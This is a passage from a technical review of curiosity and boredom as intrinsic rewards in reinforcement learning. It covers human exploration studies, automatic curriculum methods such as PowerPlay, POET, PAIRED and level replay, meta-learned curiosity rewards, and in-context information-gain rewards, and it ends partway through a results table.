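The long name refers to these two tendencies. A homeostatic drive returns a system to equilibrium, as the meta-model does by making outcomes familiar. A heterostatic drive pushes it away from equilibrium, as the policy does by seeking outcomes the meta-model does not yet predict.

Suppose a learner is at a crossroads with four exits, each leading to a different place that the forward model predicts with certainty. The meta-model starts by giving each place a probability of 1/4, so the gap is 2 bits whichever way the learner goes. If the learner keeps going north until the meta-model gives that place a probability of 61/64 and the others 1/64 each, the gap for north falls to 0.07 bits. The learner has then earned 1.93 bits and can earn almost nothing more there. Meanwhile, the gap for each other exit has grown to 6 bits, so the more the learner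 repeats going north, the more it can gain by going another way.

This reward can keep a learner moving after its world model has nothing left to learn, but the learner may still stay in the solved environment. If the meta-model forgets about north while adapting to east, the learner can earn reward indefinitely by alternating long spells of each. Training on a mixture of old and new experience, as Yu and colleagues did, should limit this.

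Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation without randomness. The learner moved around a square in which one point attracted it and others repelled it. It gathered data for 30,000 steps, then trained on that data for 30,000 rounds. They then measured the error of the learner's forward model on situations spread evenly over the environment. They ran each version 128 times.

| Version | Average error of the forward model |
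| --- | --- |
| Evenly sampled data, no exploration needed | 0.84% |
| Boredom algorithm | 1.24% |
| Reward for the fall in prediction error | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from other runs, no planning | 1.30% |
| Random numbers as rewards, no planning | 1.63% |
| Random moves | 22.15% |

The advantage over a reward for falling prediction error is statistically clear but small, less than 4% of the error. The result is harder to interpret because the version with copied rewards did almost as well as the one rewarded for progress. At each step, it received a reward drawn at random from those the boredom algorithm had earned at the same point in other runs, so its rewards had nothing to do with what it had just done. Even using random numbers as rewards brought the error down to 1.63%, presumably because they made the policy push in one direction long enough to escape the attracting point, which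 trapped the learner that moved at random. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for boredom as a guide to where a learner should go. It also took place in a single environment without an exit.

### What people do when they stop learning

The psychological evidence on boredom is mixed. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which bored people had faster heart rates and sweatier skin, which suggests that boredom prepares them to look for something new, but other studies associate boredom with low arousal. Findings on creativity also conflict. In a 1990 study, students who reported boredom while writing an essay wrote less creatively, but they were not free to stop. Yu and colleagues suggest that boredom may only signal disengagement, and that what happens next depends on whether the person can leave.

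More recent experiments let people leave whenever they like. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game with four families of monsters. In each round, a player saw a monster from one family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three families, the food depended on the monster's appearance, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, it was random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players chose which family to see in each of 250 further rounds. About half were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test.

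Ten and colleagues modelled each player's choices with a score for every family:

score = w_PC × (recent success rate) + w_LP × (recent learning progress)

Both quantities come from the player's last 15 guesses about a family, and progress is the difference in success between the earlier and later guesses. The weights w_PC and w_LP describe how much each quantity attracted a particular player. Combining the two quantities fitted the choices better than either alone for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of those who weren't. The average weight on progress was about the same in both groups, so people seem to monitor their progress without being asked.

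Following progress also seemed to keep players away from the random family. Ten and colleagues compared players who mostly followed progress with players who mostly sought out low success rates. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. The second group also spent more time on the random family. The researchers grouped the players after the game, based on the choices they had made, so the comparison does not prove that following progress caused the better results.

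On average, the players without instructions preferred families in which they already did well, and spent 33% of their rounds on the easiest one. In this they were not much like machines that get bored with solved tasks. Instructions to learn made players leave easy tasks, but often for the random family, which they could never learn. These players spent 37% of their rounds on it.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, looked more directly at when people leave. Their 55 participants guessed where one of three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge, and could switch characters at any time. Good guesses earned no reward. The characters differed in how widely their hiding places were scattered and how often their favourite spot moved. People stayed longer with a character while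 they were making progress, and a one-standard-deviation increase in progress lowered their rate of switching by about 12%.

This effect is small and may not be about learning. Poli and colleagues measured progress as the previous error minus the current one, using errors from a model of the participant's learning. A bad miss after a lucky guess therefore counts as negative progress, and people may simply have left after bad misses. An earlier experiment with 64 games found no link between the progress people reported and the games they chose next, though Poli and colleagues argue that such reports are unreliable.

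Curiosity may also be less sensitive to effort than an opportunity-cost account of boredom would suggest. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expected effort did not affect how curious people were, although it might still affect whether they decide to act. Curiosity also varies between individuals, and *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) associates autistic traits with more effective curiosity-driven exploration.

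When Poli and colleagues' participants switched characters, novelty influenced their choice between the other two more than expected progress did. An advantage of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. Novelty mattered less as the game went on, perhaps because people had by then seen enough of each character to judge how much more they could learn from it.

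## How can a learner find or create environments it has not solved?

Leaving a solved environment helps only if there is an unsolved one to go to. In a simulation, the learner or a second program can create one, and several systems built since 2011 do this. The hard part is producing a task that is possible, within reach and worth learning, not just one that the learner fails.

### Inventing a task together with its solution

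Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes an algorithm that looks for a new task and a way to solve it at the same time. It starts with a solver, the program that carries out tasks, and tries out candidates that each propose a task and a change to the solver. PowerPlay accepts a candidate if it can show that

1. the old solver fails the new task,
2. the changed solver succeeds at it, and
3. the changed solver still succeeds at every task accepted earlier.

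It then stores the task, keeps the changed solver and starts again. The first test rules out solved tasks and the second rules out impossible ones. The third prevents the learner from repeatedly earning credit by forgetting a skill and relearning it.

PowerPlay can test candidate programs in phases. In phase m, a candidate of length l bits may run for up to 2^(m − l) steps, so a 10-bit candidate gets 32 steps in phase 15 and 1,024 in phase 20. Each extra bit halves the time allowed, which is the same trade-off as in Schmidhuber's compression measure with running time. These steps must cover inventing the task, changing the solver and running all three tests. PowerPlay accepts the first candidate that passes, so it tends to pick the unsolved task that is quickest to find, solve and check.

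The third test can require a lot of computation. If PowerPlay rechecks every old task each time, accepting 1,000 tasks takes 0 + 1 + … + 999 = 499,500 rechecks, plus those for rejected candidates. Schmidhuber proposes recording which parts of the solver each task uses, so that after a change to one part, only the tasks that depend on it need rechecking. Because checking uses up a candidate's time, the search is then more likely to find changes that affect few old tasks, and the solver tends to divide into modules.

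None of the tests checks whether a task is worth solving. At first, even copying an input to the output passes, until the solver can copy inputs in general. A solver with spare memory could also add arbitrary entries to a list, such as "answer 417 with 1" and "answer 418 with 0", and every entry would pass. Schmidhuber replies that memory eventually runs out, which forces the solver to find shorter solutions that cover many tasks, and that reusing old code is often quicker. This limits the number of trivial tasks but doesn't make the remaining ones useful. He also concedes that a long series of easy tasks may delay the hard ones, and that self-made tasks may slow down learning on tasks from outside.

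*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes tests of the algorithm on two small problems. In the first, a network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1, and a new task was to reverse its label for some point. About half of the search time went into simplifying the network. The border between the two labels was simple at first and became more winding as the easy reversals ran out.

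In the second, a recurrent network moved a small window over a photograph of Lugano. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, it accepted 340 tasks: 67 were new skills and 273 simplified the network. A skill typically used about 600 of the network's 1,120 connections, but learning a new one changed only 2.9 connections on average, so new skills mostly reused existing connections.

But the definition of a skill was very loose. PowerPlay picked an input on which the network did not yet halt in time and changed a few connections until it did. The internal state the network had reached by then became the goal. Such a task is new and solvable, but it is hard to see a use for it. Srivastava and colleagues set no tasks from outside, so the experiments don't show whether the skills help with anything else.

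### Keeping tasks of middling difficulty

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used a looser test that accepts tasks that have not yet been solved. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. It keeps a collection of courses, each with its own policy. It repeatedly creates new courses by randomly changing old ones, trains every policy on its own course, and tries policies on each other's courses in case one does better than the current policy there.

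POET adds a new course to its collection only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. The walker loses 100 points for falling over, and a course counts as solved at 230, so a score of 50 means the walker gets some way along the course but is far from mastering it. If too many courses pass, POET prefers those with lower scores. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, required at least one existing solver to succeed on a new maze straight away, which excluded mazes that a solver could have learned with a little practice.

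Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers from scratch on each. The best scores in five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. POET's walkers, which had practised on other courses first, scored above 230 on all three.

The limits of 50 and 300 suit only this walker and scoring method, so every new kind of environment needs its own limits. *Enhanced POET* (2020) also points out that the original system was tested in a limited domain and had no general measure of whether it was still making progress.

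### Why the hardest levels are impossible

A more general approach is to let a second program, the teacher, choose the levels. A level is one version of an environment, such as a maze with a particular arrangement of walls. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) explains that rewarding the teacher when the learner does badly fails, because the teacher can wall off the goal.

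Rewarding the teacher for the learner's regret avoids this problem. Regret is the best achievable reward minus the learner's average reward. The table compares the two rules on three imaginary mazes.

| Maze | Best achievable reward | Learner's average reward | Teacher's reward for difficulty | Teacher's reward for regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.05 |
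| Winding maze | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher rewarded for difficulty chooses a maze whose goal is walled off, from which the learner can learn nothing, while one rewarded for regret chooses a winding but solvable maze.

In practice, the teacher does not know the best achievable reward. The method that Dennis and colleagues propose, PAIRED, estimates it with a second learner that plays the same levels:

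regret ≈ (second learner's best reward over several attempts) − (first learner's average reward)

The teacher and the second learner both try to increase this difference, and the first learner tries to reduce it. An impossible maze earns the teacher no reward because both learners fail. If quick solutions earn more reward, the teacher has an incentive to choose the easiest maze that the first learner still fails. Suppose the second learner earns 0.9 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one, while the first fails both. The short maze gives the teacher more reward until the first learner masters it.

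Dennis and colleagues prove that if the teacher and both learners reach an equilibrium, and the teacher and the second learner are jointly doing as well as they can, the first learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. When success and failure are clearly separated and some policy can solve every solvable level, a policy with the smallest worst-case regret also solves them all. But learners that train against each other don't always reach an equilibrium.

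They trained learners on small mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones designed by people. The table gives the success rates on the two hardest designs named in their discussion.

| Levels used for training | Labyrinth | Maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen for regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Chosen for difficulty | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

The second learner is a weak point of PAIRED. If a maze is solvable but neither learner can solve it yet, its estimated regret is zero, just like that of an impossible maze, so zero regret is ambiguous in the same way as zero progress. Exploration is also hard for the teacher, because it places the walls one at a time and finds out only at the end whether the maze was any good.

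### Replaying and editing levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) generates levels at random and repeats the most promising ones, without using a trained teacher. During each attempt, the learner keeps a value estimate, which is a running prediction of how much reward is still to come. A level's score is the average size of the errors in this prediction during the latest attempt. If the learner always fails or always succeeds at a level, it can learn to predict the result, and the score drops. On levels at the edge of its ability, results keep changing as it improves, so the errors stay large.

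The probability of replaying a level combines its score with its staleness, the number of episodes since the learner last played it:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(by score) + ρ × P(by staleness)

where ρ sets the balance. The staleness term sends the learner back to old levels from time to time. Without it, a level that the learner had mastered and then forgotten could keep its old low score and never come up again.

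This method resembles the 1990 curiosity reward, but it uses errors in predicting reward instead of errors in predicting observations. A learner can therefore get stuck on levels with random rewards, just as one using the 1990 reward can get stuck on random observations.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. It improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the games. Combined with the previous best method, it raised average scores by more than 76% over standard training.

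Random generation becomes less useful as the learner improves, because few random levels are still both challenging and solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, a method that edits levels that already have high estimated regret. ACCEL adds or removes a few obstacles, then has the learner attempt the edited level without training on it. If the estimated regret is high, ACCEL saves the level for later training. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and gradually produced complicated mazes without any reward for complexity.

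The trained learners then tried mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, much larger than the ones they had trained on. ACCEL's learners solved 53% of them, compared with 25% for Prioritized Level Replay, and the other methods failed. The successful learners roughly followed the rule of keeping to the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

On walking courses like POET's, ACCEL also produced extremely difficult courses, with less than 0.5% of the simulated steps POET used. But ACCEL trains a single walker for all courses, while POET trains a specialist for each one. ACCEL's walker solved 12% of a varied set of extremely difficult courses, compared with 1% for Prioritized Level Replay. Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that POET's specialists may solve individual courses that their generalist cannot.

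### Learnability

If a task has only two outcomes, success and failure, there is a much simpler way to score it. For a success rate p, learnability is

p × (1 − p)

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes this score from earlier work. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from and the second is the room for improvement, so their product roughly measures expected improvement. The table compares the score with true regret, assuming the level is solvable and success is worth 1.

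| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is highest on a level that the learner never solves, although trial and error then has no successes to learn from. Learnability peaks when the learner succeeds half the time. PAIRED's estimate of regret can exactly equal learnability. If both learners have a success rate of p and the second gets two attempts, its best result is a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Subtracting the first learner's average, p, leaves p(1 − p), which is the learnability.

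Rutherford and colleagues examined two common estimates of regret that need no second learner. Positive value loss averages the learner's value errors but counts only those where the learner did better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the learner's current value estimate from the highest reward it has obtained on a level. The researchers collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the learner never solved to those it always solved, and compared both estimates with the learner's success rate.

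They conclude that such estimates track success rate rather than regret, so learners spend much of their training on levels they have already mastered. Their detailed results support this less strongly. Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as half-learned ones.

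Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value estimates are poor because the robot sees little of its surroundings. For example, suppose the learner can't tell levels apart at the start and predicts a reward of 0.7 on all of them. If the highest reward it has earned on a level is 1, the level's Maximum Monte Carlo score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, whether the learner has mastered the level or solves it half the time. A solvable level that it has never solved scores 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, although its true regret is 1.

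Sampling For Learnability tries the current policy on thousands of random levels (5,000 by default) and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a level. The learner then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels, and the method periodically rebuilds the collection.

To compare the methods, the researchers tried each trained policy ten times on 10,000 random solvable levels and picked out the levels where it did worst. They then ran the policy on those levels again, so that levels it had failed by chance would not distort the score. In the single-robot task, all methods had similar average success, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst levels. It also outperformed the other methods with several robots, in a standard maze environment, and in a set of tasks with varying rules.

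In the single-robot task, a method given the true regret did about as well when it was restricted to solvable levels. This suggests that the problem is more with the estimates of regret than with the idea itself. *TRACED* (2025) looks for a better approximation of regret, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects its levels by p(1 − p).

The simple score is unreliable when successes are rare. If the learner solves a level one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and in that case the level will seem to have no learnability.

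Randomness is a more serious problem. A learner that has to guess a coin flip succeeds half the time, so the task always gets the maximum score of 0.25. The score, p(1 − p), is the variance of a random event with probability p, and it doesn't distinguish chance from unfinished learning. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to deterministic tasks with two outcomes.

Hidden information can have the same effect even without randomness in the environment. Suppose two levels look identical, but the goal is behind the left door in one and behind the right door in the other, and the learner may open only one door. If it picks at random, both levels have a regret of 0.5 and a learnability of 0.25, and practice cannot raise its average success rate over the pair. A teacher that uses either measure can therefore keep choosing these levels, much as a curious agent keeps watching a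 noisy TV. Measuring whether the success rate is rising would help, but it would take many more attempts.

### Novel, learnable and interesting

These methods choose the next task, but a designer may also want to know whether the supply will ever run out. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for a given observer if its output stays both novel and learnable. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The definition has two conditions:

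- Novelty: for any fixed t, and however large T is, some later output has a larger expected error than output T.
- Learnability: for any fixed T, the expected error falls as t grows.

A puzzle maker that adds one new rule to each puzzle, with every rule carrying 3 bits of information, would satisfy both conditions. An observer who has seen t puzzles knows t rules, so the error in predicting puzzle T is L(t, T) = 3 × (T − t) bits. This error grows for puzzles further ahead and shrinks with each puzzle seen. Television static satisfies neither condition once the observer knows the odds, because the error then stays the same. POET's courses eventually fail the novelty condition because their stumps, gaps and steps all have a maximum size.

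The answer also depends on the observer, since a pseudo-random series is noise only to those who cannot find the seed.

The puzzle maker also shows that a system can keep producing novel, learnable tasks that have no value, since its rules may be arbitrary. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tries to address this. Suppose a learner in a game like *Minecraft* has learned to collect one piece of wood. Collecting two pieces is a new task, as is collecting three, and a learner rewarded for progress could spend a long time on such variations. OMNI gives a language model a description of what the learner can already do and asks which other tasks would be interesting. The learner then practises the tasks the model selects that are also currently learnable. The rationale is that language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or boring. In the experiments,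 this worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

The language model judge may reject tasks that would have been useful. Wang and colleagues found that transferring agents between obstacle courses was essential to POET's success, and they stress how hard it is to predict which course will help an agent solve another. A language model can recognise a dull variation, but it is less clear whether it can tell when a dull task would prepare the learner for a later one.

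### Training inside generated worlds

All of these systems need a simulator that someone has built to practise in, though OMNI's judge does not depend entirely on it. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulator with a learned world model. The researchers first train the model on recordings of players, ranging from random to expert, in Procgen games. It learns to generate the next image from the previous images and actions, while separate networks predict the reward and when the episode ends. The researchers then freeze these networks, and the learner practises entirely inside the generated game.

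A "level" here is a starting image from the recordings and a number of steps to generate. Half the time, the learner gets a random start and a random length. The rest of the time, it replays a start that Prioritized Level Replay picked based only on value errors where the result was better than predicted. Across seven games, the trained learners did significantly better on unseen levels of the real games than leading methods that learned from the same kind of recordings.

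This way of choosing levels could also favour those where the world model makes mistakes. If the model wrongly generates a reward, the result is better than the learner predicted, so the level gets a high score and comes up again. The score drops once the learner expects the false reward, but by then it has learned to pursue a reward that doesn't exist in the real game.

A learner that practices inside a frozen world model can get better at acting, but it cannot discover how the game works in parts that the model's training data didn't cover. It has to return to the real game to collect new observations and update the model.

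## Can a learner acquire its curiosity by meta-learning?

People designed the curiosity rewards in the previous sections by hand. A computer can also search for a curiosity reward by trying many candidates in many environments and keeping those that help learners most. Alternatively, it can train a policy that explores well from its first step in a new environment. Both approaches have worked in small environments, but their results depend heavily on the environments used in the search.

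### Three time scales

A learner acts within each episode and uses its rewards to improve its policy over its lifetime, which may include thousands of episodes. Meta-learning here means learning over many lifetimes, each with a new learner in a new environment. An outer search can change the reward that all of these learners learn from.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function for a given learning algorithm, set of candidate reward functions, distribution of environments, and fitness function that scores a whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is the candidate whose learners have the highest average fitness. The learners never see their fitness, and the best reward function need not resemble the fitness function.

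In the first experiment, a learner lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Every step on which it isn't hungry adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing, but a thirsty learner can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the learner was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry. This 0.04 penalty for thirst was close to ideal. Without it, learners had lower fitness, and some other reward functions made drinking so attractive that learners didn't eat enough.

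The second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. Two closed boxes contain food, which escapes unless the learner eats it immediately after opening the box. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so fitness stays at zero whatever the learner does. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half-open and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Opening a box therefore reduced the penalty, and the learner practised this for the first half of its life. When food appeared, it could start eating at once, while a learner rewarded only for eating still had to discover that opening boxes led to food.

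The reward doesn't depend on learning, even though this behavior looks like play. The reward also doesn't fade, so the learner would keep opening empty boxes long after it had mastered them.

### A reward with a memory

To fade, a reward needs some record of what the learner has already done. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a recurrent network that takes in the history of the whole lifetime and outputs the reward for the current step. Each lifetime begins with a random policy that trains only on this reward. The outer search changes the reward network's weights η to increase the extrinsic reward over the lifetime, following the gradient

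average of G × ∇_θ log π(a|s) × ∇_η θ

The last factor describes how a change in the reward network would have changed the policy's weights θ. The middle factor describes how those weights affect the probability of the action the learner took, and G is the extrinsic reward from then until the end of the lifetime. Tracing these effects through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues traced them through only a fixed number of updates and trained another network to estimate the rewards still to come.

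In one environment, an invisible goal stays in the same place throughout a learner's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward led new learners to unvisited places until they found the goal, then straight back to it in every later episode. Rewards based on visit counts or on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept learners exploring even after they had found it. The learned reward was better because it reflected the fact that each of these environments has only one goal.

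Another environment has three objects whose values change between lifetimes. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A learner that considers only the current episode should always take C, which is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for A. Over a long lifetime, it is better to try both A and C and then keep taking the better one, which is worth 0.40 per episode on average. The learned reward led learners to do this and to avoid B. It worked less well when Zheng and colleagues trained it to maximise the return of single episodes, because a disappointing episode with A then counted only as a loss.

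In one version, A and C swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the current favourite turned negative. The policy became more random and adapted quickly once the values changed. This is a form of boredom, but the reward network had learned its timing in earlier lifetimes.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their method with RL², which meta-learns a recurrent policy instead of a reward. RL² did better under familiar conditions because its learners already knew how to move around, while the others began with random policies. When the researchers swapped the actions for left and right and for up and down, RL² did badly. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where a learner ended up, not on which action took it there. It also worked for learners with extra diagonal moves and for those that used a different learning algorithm.

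### Searching through programs

*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) searched for short programs that compute a curiosity reward. Each program combines up to seven operations, such as training a network, storing recent observations or measuring a distance. The networks in a program adjust their size and type to the environment, so the same program can run on images or on a robot's joint angles. A reward network that takes in grid positions cannot be used on joint angles without changes. Random Network Distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module can both be written as such programs.

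After removing duplicates and programs that could not work, Alet and colleagues had about 52,000 candidates. A program's score was the number of different cells that a learner using it visited in a small grid world. To test the most promising programs first, they used a simple model to predict each program's score from its operations. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.54, but this was good enough that they could test just half of the candidates, which took 13 days on one graphics processor.

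The winner, called FAST, needs only five operations. It trains a network g to guess the learner's last action from the situation the action led to, and its reward is

r = ‖g(s_{t+1}) − g(s_t)‖

The learner therefore gets more reward when it moves between situations that the network associates with different actions. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of FAST, and the other three used a more complicated idea that Alet and colleagues struggled to interpret.

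To use these programs in tasks with extrinsic rewards, Alet and colleagues also searched for a formula to combine the two kinds of reward. For small intrinsic rewards, the best one is roughly

(1 − t/T) × r_int + (t/T) × r_ext

where t is the learner's age in steps and T its lifespan. A learner with this formula loses its curiosity with age, whether or not it has finished exploring.

More than 90% of the programs that did well in the grid world also did well at landing a simulated spacecraft and at swinging up a jointed arm, although these tasks use numbers instead of images and last at least 15 times as long. The spacecraft task is not a fully independent test, because the search for the combining formula also used it. The table shows the results on two simulated robots, with ranges of one standard deviation around the average episode reward.

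| Intrinsic reward | Four-legged "ant" | One-legged "hopper" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constants or random numbers | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| The 16 best programs | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The search therefore matched human designers on the robots but didn't beat them. It also provides little evidence about which kind of curiosity is best. It could not have found a reward for learning progress, because the programming language didn't cover such rewards, and counting cells favours programs that keep a learner moving. Nothing built into FAST makes its reward fade in a familiar environment. If the policy does different things in neighbouring situations, the learner can keep earning reward by going back and forth between them.

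### Learning what to ask

A learner can also keep a fixed rule for its reward and learn which questions or goals to apply it to. In 1997 Schmidhuber proposed a scheme in which two players design experiments together. Each experiment is a program with a computable yes-or-no result. For example, the players might ask whether a certain memory cell will contain the number 5 when a program stops. If both agree to the experiment but predict different results, the system runs it. The player who predicted correctly gets a reward of 1, and the other gets −1.

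Suppose one player thinks the probability of "yes" is 80% and the other thinks it is 30%. The first expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by betting on "yes", and the second expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by betting on "no", so both accept. Neither expects to gain anything by betting on a coin they know to be fair. Once the loser learns the answer, the players agree and can't bet on that question again, so they have to find a new one. A question can concern a single abstract feature of an observation, so the players don't have to predict every pixel, as the early curious learners did.

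Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, applies a similar idea to goals. A subjective function scores possible goals by the learner's own current state, so two learners in the same environment may choose different ones. Gershman's main example is the expected prediction error

U = V − V̂

where V is the reward the learner would actually collect on average if it pursued the goal, with later rewards discounted, and V̂ is its current estimate of V. If a learner estimates 0.2 for a goal that would really bring 0.7, the goal scores 0.5. With practice the estimate rises to 0.7 and the score falls to zero, so the learner moves on. An impossible goal with an estimate of zero also scores zero. Gershman adds that a learner can't cheat by declaring everything rewarding, because it would then expect the rewards and its prediction errors would vanish.

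U is hard to calculate because the learner doesn't know V. If it did, it would use V as its estimate. Instead, it has to guess which goals it currently underrates. Optimism also causes a problem. High starting estimates for untried actions help an ordinary reward maximiser to explore, but this learner avoids overestimated goals because they have negative scores. Gershman sees a parallel in people who avoid medical tests or other information that might disappoint them.

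### Measuring progress with a frozen model

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* uses a hand-written formula for the reward and meta-learning to produce the policy. The researchers first train a sequence model, the kind of network used for language models, to predict each observation from the history so far. The training data comes from a program acting at random in a large family of environments. The researchers then freeze the model's weights. In a new environment, its predictions still improve as the history in its input grows, so it can serve as a world model without further training.

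Next, they train a policy on many environments from the same family, using a reward based on the frozen model's predictions. The aim is a policy that can investigate a new environment in that family from the start, without the reward.

The paper compares three rewards for an observation:

- Surprisal is the model's surprise at the observation, in bits.
- The description-length reward is learning progress as in the three-room example: how much less surprising the same result would be if the learner repeated the trial.
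- The summed reward is new. For every later observation, it takes the log probability the model gives with the current observation in the history, subtracts the log probability without it, and adds up the differences.

A coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value shows how they differ. The model gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip and 2/3 after one head. The table shows the average rewards for the first flip, along with the true information gain about the bias.

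| Quantity | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Surprisal | 1.00 |
| Description-length reward | 0.42 |
| Information gain | 0.28 |
| Summed reward, with ten flips to follow | 0.22 |
| Summed reward, with one flip to follow | 0.08 |

The paper proves that this order holds in general when the result of a trial depends only on the action and the hidden rules, not on the current state. On average, the description-length reward is never below the information gain, and the summed reward is never above it. The description-length reward's error shrinks as the history grows, but by then there is little left to learn. The summed reward's error shrinks as more data follows the observation, so this reward can be nearly exact even for an early observation.

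In a short episode, the summed reward can be higher for a trial in which the learner learns less. Suppose there are two lamps, each permanently on or off, and the learner can look twice. If it looks at both lamps, it learns 2 bits but gets no reward, because neither look helps to predict the other. If it looks at the same lamp twice, it learns 1 bit and gets a reward of 1.

### When the next observation depends on the last

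In most environments, what happens next depends on the learner's current situation, which causes problems for all three rewards. The model cannot supply the description-length reward because that requires a new prediction for the previous situation that takes its result into account. Once the result is in the history, the model predicts from the new situation instead.

The summed reward is still computable, but it includes a bonus unrelated to learning the rules. Suppose a light switches between red and green with a probability of 10% at every step, and the learner has already learned this. Seeing the current colour still helps it predict the next one. Predicting the next colour from only the colour two steps before it gives an average surprise of 0.68 bits, and adding the colour in between reduces this to 0.47 bits. The learner therefore earns 0.21 bits per step for watching the light, even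 though it has no more rules to learn. Longer episodes don't remove this bonus, so this is another version of the noisy TV problem.

A better formula can't remove the problem completely. The paper proves that the average of any reward based on finitely many of the model's predictions differs from the information gain in some environments of this kind.

The proof uses the same sort of light. Suppose the light switches with a probability of 25% in every environment of one family, while in another family the probability is 10% in half of the environments and 40% in the rest. For the first possible switch, a model trained on either family predicts 25%, so any reward based on this prediction has the same average in both. But there is nothing to learn in the first family, while in the second, seeing whether the light switches gives 0.09 bits of information about the rules. Predictions for longer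 sequences would distinguish these two families, but the probability of any sequence of Q colours depends only on the first Q − 1 moments of the switching probability (its average, the average of its square, and so on). For any Q, there are two families that match in all of these moments but differ in their average noise, and therefore in how much there is to learn.

Shorter sequences cause errors in the coin example too, but longer episodes remove them there. For longer episodes to do the same in general environments, a reward of the same type as the summed one would have to skip more and more observations after the current one, then compare predictions over a longer and longer stretch after the gap. Sequence models predict poorly across such gaps.

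### Functions, codes and potions

All three experiments use environments where trials don't depend on the current state. In the first, the learner estimates an unknown smooth function over a square by measuring it at about 25 points. The square is a checkerboard of tiles where measurements are almost exact and tiles where they are very noisy. A policy trained on surprisal went to the noisy tiles, and its final estimates were worse than those from random measurements. Its estimates got worse during training even as its reward rose. Policies trained on the other two rewards did as well as one trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimates.

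The second experiment uses the code-breaking game Mastermind, with seven pegs in six colours, which gives 279,936 possible codes. The learner makes eight guesses. After each one, it finds out how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many colours are right regardless of place. In the noisy version, one colour that isn't in the code is "evil", and the game replaces every guessed peg of that colour with a random one before scoring the guess. The learner doesn't know which colour is evil.

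The third is a version of Alchemy, a game in which potions transform stones according to hidden rules. There are 108 kinds of stone and six potions, and the learner has five steps to find out as much as it can. The noisy version has one kind of stone that always turns into a random stone.

| Environment | Surprisal | Description-length and summed rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function with noisy tiles | Worse than random | As good as training on the task |
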